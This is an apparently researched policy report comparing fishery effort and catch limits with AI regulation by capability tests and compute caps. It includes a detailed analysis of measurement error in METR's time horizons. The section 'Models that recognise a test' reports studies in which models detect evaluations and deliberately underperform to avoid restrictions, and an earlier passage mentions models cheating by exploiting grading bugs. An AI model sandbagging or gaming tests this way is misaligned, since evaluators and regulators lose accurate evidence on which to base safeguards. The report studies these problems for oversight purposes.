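The Faroese government had good reason to try limiting fishing days, because Faroese boats catch cod, haddock and saithe together. Under the catch limits of 1994, crews threw away large amounts of fish after filling their quota for one species. With a limit on days, they could land everything they caught. The system's designers also expected crews to pursue whichever species was most plentiful, which would automatically protect the scarce ones.

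Most crews went after cod instead, even when it was scarce, because it was the most valuable. Liu and Heino report that an appraisal ten years after the change found that the system had not controlled the share of the main stocks that boats killed. Later assessments found the same.

Liu and Heino then tested whether the designers' assumption held more generally. They simulated a fleet that fishes for two species, has a fixed number of days and always seeks the highest profit. They ran the model 50,000 times with different prices, catchabilities, schooling behaviour and ability to catch one species without the other. In 87% of cases where the two species began equally abundant, neither ended the season more than twice as abundant as the other. But when one began twice as abundant, the gap widened in about half of the cases. An effort limit was therefore about as likely to make things worse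 for the scarce species as to protect it.

The Pacific Vessel Day Scheme has done better, at least for the governments that run it. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement introduced it in 2007. They decide how much tuna the fleets should catch, estimate how many fishing days that will take, and divide the days among the member countries. Each country sells its days, mostly to foreign fleets. *Heterogeneous Agents and Mechanism Design in Cooperative Resource Management* (Talagi, 2019) finds that the members' fishing revenue rose significantly because they could bargain as a group.

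The number of days and the total catch also rose steadily, and the scheme has no upper limit on catch. Talagi describes growing concern about overfishing and proposals to sell rights to tonnes of fish instead of days, but the members still use the scheme. In 2022, regional scientists assessed skipjack, the scheme's main species, and found that it was not overfished.

Talagi's models favour catch-based licences, which bring in more revenue than day licences when one country runs the fishery. With two countries, the models still favour catch-based licences under ideal conditions, but managers without perfect information may find it hard to reach their targets for catch and stock. Talagi also questions whether the members could monitor catches well enough to make the change. A limit on fishing days may be better than a catch limit that nobody can check, even if boats catch more per day over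 time.

### Restraint when nobody can see who cheats

Fishers who share a stock for many years can also restrain one another, even without a government, if each expects overfishing to bring retaliation. It is easy to retaliate against the right person if everyone can see what everyone else catches. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006) models a fishery where they can't. The fishers see how many fish are in the sea before and after each season, so they know the total catch exactly. If it is too high, they can tell that someone cheated, but not who.

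The users therefore have to punish the whole group. After a season of cheating, everyone deliberately overfishes for one season and makes a loss. Then they all return to the agreed catch and the stock recovers. Anyone who refuses to take part in the punishment triggers another round, so users do better by taking part. Tarui and colleagues set the loss so that it cancels out all the later gains from cooperation. No harsher threat is possible, because a user can always stop fishing and earn nothing.

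This threat is enough to keep everyone at the catch that is best for the group if users care enough about future earnings and none can profit by breaking ranks during the punishment. A larger group increases the temptation to cheat, since each user's share of the agreed catch is smaller, but it also makes it harder to profit during the punishment, when the others are overfishing. In one numerical example, four users could therefore cooperate more easily than three, though cooperation became harder again as the group grew further.

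Real users rarely know the total so precisely. A poor breeding season can make an honestly fished stock look overfished. Tarui and colleagues leave this case to future work and point to an earlier model by Green and Porter (1984). In that model, companies agree to limit production but see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats or if demand is weak. They respond to any sufficiently low price with a period of full competition. Nobody cheats in the model, but weak demand still sets off these periods, and the companies go through with them because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

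The same reasoning applies to a fishery. Suppose each user earns 10 a year while everyone holds back, and a user who cheats earns an extra 6 that year. If the stock looks low, everyone fishes freely for an agreed number of years and earns nothing, as in Gordon's open fishery. The table shows the shortest such punishment that deters cheating, assuming users value later years as much as the present one and the stock recovers as soon as the punishment ends.

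| Chance of a low reading if all are honest | Chance if one user cheats | Years of punishment needed | Average yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 60% | 2 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 50% | 4 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 40% | No length is enough | 0 |

In the second row, bad luck triggers a two-year punishment after ten good years on average, so the users earn 100 over twelve years, or 8.3 a year. Cheating raises the chance of a punishment by 50 percentage points. Since a punishment takes away two years of average earnings, a user who cheats gains 6 but expects to lose about 8.3. A one-year punishment would not deter cheating, because the expected loss would be only about 4.5.

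As the readings become noisier, honest users spend more of their time being punished for bad luck. In the last row, a low reading is such weak evidence of cheating that no agreement on these terms can survive. The users could try a looser agreement with a larger permitted catch, which would leave less to gain by exceeding it.

Users can also improve the information by watching one another. Tarui and colleagues note that in the successful communities Ostrom and others studied, members typically do the monitoring themselves and limit who may use the resource. One of Ostrom's examples is Alanya in Turkey, where fishers draw lots for fishing spots and then move to the next spot each day. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the person whose turn it is, so the fishers can enforce the rule with almost no effort. They also know whom to blame, so they don't need to punish the group.

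Laboratory experiments have produced similar evidence. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, found that information about others' actions affected how much participants cooperated. Janssen attributes this to most people in such experiments being conditional cooperators, who hold back if others do. But Ostrom's evidence comes largely from small, stable communities, and foreign tuna fleets spread across the Pacific have far fewer chances to watch one another.

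### Using several limits at once

When records of fishing days and catch are both unreliable, a regulator can limit both. *Combining control measures for more effective management of fisheries under uncertainty* (Stefansson and Rosenberg, 2005) tested this in a simulated fishery loosely based on Icelandic cod. The simulated managers had uncertain information and could limit effort, limit catch or close areas to fishing. The model divided the sea into areas so that closures had a realistic effect. The paper compared each measure alone with combinations of them on stock survival and fleet earnings. Combinations generally protected better against uncertainty than any single measure.

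The last section's example helps to explain why. Managers want the fleet to take 20% of the stock and set limits of 20,000 tonnes and 2,000 boat-days. Suppose that the true stock is equally likely to be 80,000 or 125,000 tonnes, and that a boat-day is equally likely to take 0.0125% or 0.008% of it. With either limit alone, the fleet takes 25% of the stock half of the time and 16% the other half. If it has to stop at whichever limit it reaches first, it takes 25% only when managers have both overestimated the stock and underestimated the share a boat-day takes, which happens a quarter of the time. The drawback is that the fleet takes a smaller share on average, 18.25% instead of 20.5%.

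The benefit depends on the two errors being independent, which they are not if managers estimate the stock from boats' daily catches. Both limits can then be too loose at the same time.

A closed area protects fish without relying on either estimate. If 30% of the stock stays inside it all season, the fleet cannot take more than 70%, even if the managers are wrong about everything else. In the simulation, combining a catch limit with a large closed area was among the most effective ways to prevent a collapse while maintaining the fleet's earnings. Closures also improved the results of effort limits. But Stefansson and Rosenberg warn that a closed area gives fish little protection unless it is large and keeps out all the main types of fishing gear.

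## How large are the errors in AI capability evaluations?

In the prawn study, Kompas and colleagues could compare a catch limit with an effort limit because they had measured the typical error in each estimate, which was between 16% and 26%. Errors in tests of AI capability can be much larger. The best-known measure is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, and by more for the strongest models.

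Some of the error comes from using too few tasks in a test, and this error is mostly random. Biases arise when testers fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, when the test differs from the danger it is meant to represent, and when a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### Luck and the choice of tasks

If a model attempts n unrelated tasks once each and completes a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

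standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A model that completes 70 of 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 61% to 79%. A regulator with a threshold of 65% therefore could not be sure the model was above it.

Running the same test again removes only part of this error. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, reports on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

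Suppose a test has 30 tasks like these, and the model has an even chance of solving each of the mixed ones. One attempt at each task gives a standard error of 9.1 points. Six attempts at each reduce it only to 7.8, because the test may still, by chance, include too many tasks that the model always solves. Spreading the same 180 attempts over 180 different tasks would reduce it to 3.7 points.

New tasks help less if they resemble the old ones. In early 2026 METR had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and it gave less weight to each task in a large family. A task in a family of 16 counted a quarter as much as a task on its own.

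### METR's time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model would succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs. The model itself usually finishes several times faster. METR pays experienced software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI model several attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results:

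chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 1.2-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task, the upper limit of the suite at the time.

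METR calculates an interval with the bootstrap, a method that treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the tests METR might have run. It draws task families at random from the suite, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons form the interval.

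The table shows METR's intervals for six models. The first four rows come from METR's launch of its 228-task suite and predate a small correction in March 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 is the one reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
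| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 or less |

The lower end of the interval is roughly half the estimate in every row, but the upper end is much further from the estimate for the last two models than for the others. To show that a model cannot do tasks beyond a certain length, testers need tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and when METR tested Mythos Preview, only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. This is a problem for regulators, who depend on the upper end because they mostly want to know that a model is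 below a dangerous level.

An ordinary test stops distinguishing between models as they near the highest possible score. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much higher than 93%, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Their scores are close together and look precise, but a far more capable model would score about the same.

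### Twelve hours, or seven, or twenty

Published time horizon figures for Opus 4.6 differ, partly because METR corrected its own. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to 11 hours 59 minutes in March 2026 after removing a mistaken term that had made its fitted curves too shallow.

Adding or removing a single task could have had a larger effect. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that it might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours, the older figure, to 8 or 20. Estimates for earlier models were also sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some of the original tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

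The estimate for Opus 4.6 also drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks that are publicly available online, which are about 15% of the suite. METR thinks this is because the model is very good at a few optimisation tasks that happen to be public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones behind the drop. But answers leaked into the training data would produce the same drop, so a regulator who had only the scores could not have told which explanation was right.

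The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR did in an update on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the measured trend is still exponential for some capabilities. But the report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

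Part of the difficulty is that measuring how long people take is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. Even in the earlier suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

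### Errors in the human times

Estimates of how long tasks take humans are rough. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts have durations within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4.

Errors in timing the longest tasks in the suite tend to push the horizon up, even when averaged over many tasks. Suppose every hard task takes eight hours, but some are mislabelled as four hours and others as 24. A model that can do eight-hour tasks will solve some of the "24-hour" ones and look more capable than it is. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would lower leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. When METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%.

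The shape of the fitted curve can also inflate a model's estimated time horizon. Strong models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and fitting these failures requires a shallower curve, which also raises predicted success on very long tasks. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. They also raise the 80% horizons, sometimes doubling them, so a regulator who wants to know what a model can do reliably may have been getting figures that are too low.

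METR averages only the successful human attempts, which biases the horizons in the opposite direction. If three experts try a task and only the fastest one finishes, the recorded time makes the task look easier than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The reanalysis also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

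The same reanalysis found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. That is reassuring for forecasters, but a well-measured trend is not enough to determine whether a particular model is above a regulatory threshold, such as ten hours.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. For the AIs, 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult than 2-minute tasks, but difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours,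 although both are tenfold.

### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation can change a score more than any of this. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of environments that humans can solve, in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and ARC Prize, which makes the test, verified them. The gap of nearly 30 points is more than six times the standard error of a 100-task test. If a rule had set a threshold of 80%, the model would have been above or below it depending on the setup.

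Swapping one general-purpose setup for another usually matters less. METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models in both on the same tasks. The horizons of two OpenAI models fell, GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had statistically significant differences in task scores. On the 228-task suite, the three models tested in both setups got nearly the same results. The ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that a setup built around one model can make a larger difference, but it is only one case.

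Users can also succeed at more tasks by trying repeatedly, if they can tell when an attempt has worked. Someone looking for a way into a computer system, for example, may need to succeed only once. On METR's test tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in about half of its attempts on average, but it solved about two-thirds of the tasks at least once.

Weak elicitation almost always makes a model look less capable than it is, because a test setup can hide an ability but cannot create one. METR tries out prompts and tools on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, and usually needs one or two weeks per model. After release, thousands of users may spend months finding better methods. Outside evaluators may also have less access to a model than its developer.

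A model can get a falsely high score by cheating, for example by exploiting a bug in the program that grades its work. Unlike weak elicitation, cheating leaves evidence in the record of what the model did. METR uses software to search for cheating and has several people review the suspicious cases. When METR revised its task suite, it changed or removed some tasks because they were too easy to cheat on.

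### Does the test track the danger?

An accurate score may still be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. For instance, models do well on written questions about biology, which has led to fears that they could help amateurs make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested more directly whether models help novices, by randomly assigning 153 of them to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

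If AI help had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also combined the results for all the individual tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have lowered the rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

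The trial used models from mid-2025, which were already out of date when the results appeared in February 2026. A regulator can take it as evidence that models with high scores on written tests did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Trials of this kind measure the danger more directly than written tests do, but they take months to run, and the models keep improving in the meantime.

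Software tests have a similar problem. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge all of a model's work instead. The November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, Newsroom America reports, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, Epoch AI, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability.

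In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses figures that the companies published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate how long a task models can complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while those extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster, by an estimate that Naam cites. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave the benchmark figures three to four times as long as Naam's.

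These comparisons cover ordinary work, so a regulator should be careful about applying them to misuse. Much of the difficulty of office work for a model comes from vague instructions and results that are hard to judge. An attempt to break into a computer has a clear goal, and the attacker can see at once whether it worked, so it resembles METR's tasks more than ordinary work at Epoch AI. The benchmark may therefore overstate a model's usefulness to an employer but estimate its usefulness to a hacker fairly well. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a software test could miss a danger in another field.

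### Models that recognise a test

The remaining error comes from the model's own behaviour. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. OpenAI's system card for the more recent GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated.

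Recognising a test distorts a model's score only if the model then holds back. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that some models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose when a high score would have led to restrictions on them. A capability threshold creates the same situation, because a high score triggers restrictions. The paper's scenarios were artificial and do not show how often models hold back in the tests that companies use for real safety decisions.

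Suppose a model can do 70% of the tasks in a test but deliberately fails one in five of those it could do. Its expected score is 56%. The typical size of the total error combines the bias with the standard error:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

With 100 tasks, the bias is 14 points, the standard error is about 5, and the typical error is 14.9. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.5, but the typical error falls only to 14.0 because the bias doesn't change.

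If a model holds back on tests, a second evaluator may not reveal the error, because the model can recognise the second test too. Both results can agree closely and be too low, whereas two fisheries surveys with different methods will often make different mistakes, so a manager who compares them may notice an error. The regulator also can't assume that a correction based on one model will suit the next, since a more capable model may be better at recognising tests and has more capability that it could hide.

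### Which errors understate capability?

The table sorts the errors by source. Sizes in percentages and factors refer mostly to METR's 50% time horizon for recent models.

| Source of error | Size | Type | Effect on measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way, more near the top of the suite | Random | Too high or too low |
| Scores near the maximum of an ordinary test | No upper limit | Bias | Too low |
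| Shape of the fitted curve | Up to 35% | Bias | Too high |
| Rough human times | About 30%, possibly 0 to 60% | Mostly bias | Too high |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 28 to 47% | Bias | Too low |
| Weak elicitation | 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 | Bias | Too low |
| Cheating or leaked answers | Varies by test | Bias | Too high |
| Clean tasks instead of messy work | A factor of 33 to 41 in Naam's comparison | Bias | Too high for ordinary work |
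| Deliberate underperformance | Unknown | Bias | Too low |

A regulator cannot count on the biases in the two directions to cancel out. METR could estimate the effects of its curve and its human times by reanalysing data it already had, and anyone with the same data can check the result. Evaluators usually discover weak elicitation only when someone finds a better setup, and they may never discover deliberate underperformance. The biases that make a model look too weak are therefore harder to measure. They are also more dangerous for a regulator who relies on a capability threshold, because they can leave a model without safeguards it needs.

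## How well does training compute predict capability?

A compute limit avoids the errors of capability tests, but it relies on an estimate of compute efficiency, which differs widely between models and will probably keep rising. Developers can also make a model more capable with little extra training compute.

### Same compute, different scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated training compute from parameters and tokens with the usual rule of thumb. For capability they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU general-knowledge test, corrected for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

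log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score y is the natural logarithm of y / (1 − y). If a model scores 50%, an otherwise similar model with ten times the compute should score about 69%, and one with a hundred times the compute about 83%. The period term covers improvements that spread through the field, and the developer term covers whatever one company consistently does better than others. The remainder is specific to a single model and may reflect, for example, how its developer fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular use).

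Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Period and developer together explain about another fifth, and the remaining 47% is unexplained.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues use a different calculation and attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They took the best model of the first year, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best of the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. For each model, they worked out how much each term of the equation contributed to the score. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two, which alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which cancelled part of the gain.

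Compute dominates that comparison because it grew so much more than anything else. Progress shared by the whole field was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the same period. The frontier result is therefore good evidence that a cap would have held back the strongest models. But developers training right at the cap would use the same amount of compute and differ mainly in efficiency, so their models would not necessarily be about equally capable.

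Models trained with the same amount of compute could differ widely in capability. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to reach the same capability. If the typical model at a compute cap scores 50% on a test, a model at the 10th percentile would score about 35% and one at the 90th about 65%. By comparison, chance in a 100-task test would move a model's score by no more than about 6 points four times out of five, although poor elicitation can move it much further. Compute efficiency also differs between developers, by a factor of up to 61.

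On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics, the gap within a developer rises from 41-fold to 186-fold, possibly because some companies trained their models specifically for mathematics. A regulator may therefore find compute a worse guide to one dangerous skill than to general knowledge.

All these figures are rough. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to use outsiders' guesses about size and training data. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states only that the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. Leaving out the guesses did not change the main results. Most of the 809 entries are versions of 211 base models, so many have nearly the same compute figure and differ only in later training.

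The results also describe an older generation of models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data did not include the compute these models use while reasoning. When the researchers added the ten models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still most of it.

### Between 3-fold and 60-fold a year

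Compute efficiency rises far faster than effort creep in fishing, which is typically 2 or 3% a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a regulator caps training at 10²⁵. If efficiency triples every year, developers under the cap will reach the capability in about two years. If it grows 10-fold a year, they will need one year, and if it grows 60-fold, less than seven months. To keep the cap at a tenth of the compute the capability requires for two years, the regulator would have to lower it to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of that period in the slowest case and 2.8 × 10²¹ in the fastest. The
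second figure is less than a twentieth of the compute used to train the European Commission's small example model.

The highest estimate in the table comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which describes a 2024 estimate of about 3-fold as the canonical one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used two methods. The overall judgement in the last row and most of the ranges come from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The figure for Mertens and colleagues is their 7.5-fold gain converted to a yearly rate.

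| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical 2024 estimate | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5-fold | Not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | Mostly pre-training | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
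| Scher, median | Includes post-training, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, weighted average | Includes post-training, 2023–2025 | 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 |
| Epoch AI, overall judgement | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training is all the training that follows. The 2024 estimate is probably too low for current models because it leaves out post-training, which has since produced large gains.

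Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. Another measure is how much the strongest models would improve through better methods if compute stayed the same. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. The rate a regulator needs depends on whether a model with the dangerous capability already exists. If one does, the catch-up rate determines how soon others can match it with compute below the cap. If not, developers have no stronger model to learn from, so the catch-up rate may be too high.

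The data are also thin. Scher grouped models by their average score on ten benchmarks and tracked the smallest training run that reached each level. The size of that run fell about 2-fold a year at one level and 30,000-fold a year at another. Without the 30,000-fold level, the weighted average would drop from about 60-fold to about 25-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

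The 2024 estimate is not much more certain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes its original 95% interval, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 6.3-fold. Epoch AI reports that the upper end rose to 64-fold with updated data. Mertens and colleagues express their estimate as a steady yearly rate, but they found almost all of the 7.5-fold gain by the first half of 2024 and none after that.

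Researchers do not always agree on how much compute a model used. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher uses data from Epoch AI, which estimates 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a later version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Mertens and colleagues probably counted all of the model's parameters, although the model uses only a small part of them for each token. That would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, and in their results it is the least efficient of the ten major developers.

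Some improvements also save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM to match the results of a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the experiments' limit of about 10¹⁸, gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold. If that figure is roughly right, part of the apparent progress from new inventions comes from companies training larger models, which increases the benefit of a few old inventions.

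### Getting more from less training compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New ways of training models to reason then let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model trained with these methods that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could match an earlier one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

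OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because a larger one would have needed more time, experiments and data than competition with other companies allowed. Epoch AI also expected the saving in compute to be temporary, because post-training was growing so quickly that it would soon take up much of the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

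A large gain in capability can take little extra training compute. Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind compared GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The reasoning training likely added less than 10% to the compute, so a regulator who counted FLOP would have seen little difference between the two models. But the score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Some of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer.

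Running a model for longer can also replace some training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. A capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then be within reach of a model trained with 10²⁴, an example that *Beyond Training* (2026) also uses. If a normal answer costs one cent, each answer would cost between $1 and $10. Someone planning a single attack could easily pay that, even though it would be expensive for a public service with many users.

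In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Current rules typically count only the compute used to train the smaller model, leaving out the compute that went into the larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. A compute cap that everyone obeyed would limit distillation by removing the strongest models to learn from. If only one country had a cap, its developers could still learn from models trained abroad, and they may not need the owner's permission. Anthropic has disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models (cited in Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

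Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to about 10-fold. Enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it also uses 20 to 76% less compute than starting from scratch. They caution that these figures come from experiments not designed to measure the savings.

A regulator should not simply multiply all these savings together and then add the yearly drift, because the techniques overlap and the higher estimates of the drift already include gains from post-training and distillation. Extra compute at the time of use is partly separate, because the user chooses the amount after the developer has finished training.

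A limit on single training runs also leaves most of a company's research compute unrestricted. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Much of the rest goes to experiments to find out what works, and competitors who learn the results can skip many of them.

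### Would a cap slow the drift?

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a strict enough cap on compute might slow the efficiency gains that undermine the cap. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. Limiting every research project to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would limiting each project to eight H100s, a common AI chip.

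Many of the experiments were tiny by today's standards. Those in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/250,000 of the EU's threshold. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, often because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic.

The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of proving that a method holds up in large models, so the innovations took more compute than it records. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully. Barnett also found that the compute used in such experiments had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation that requires substantial training will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap near that level could slow research more than it would have in the past.

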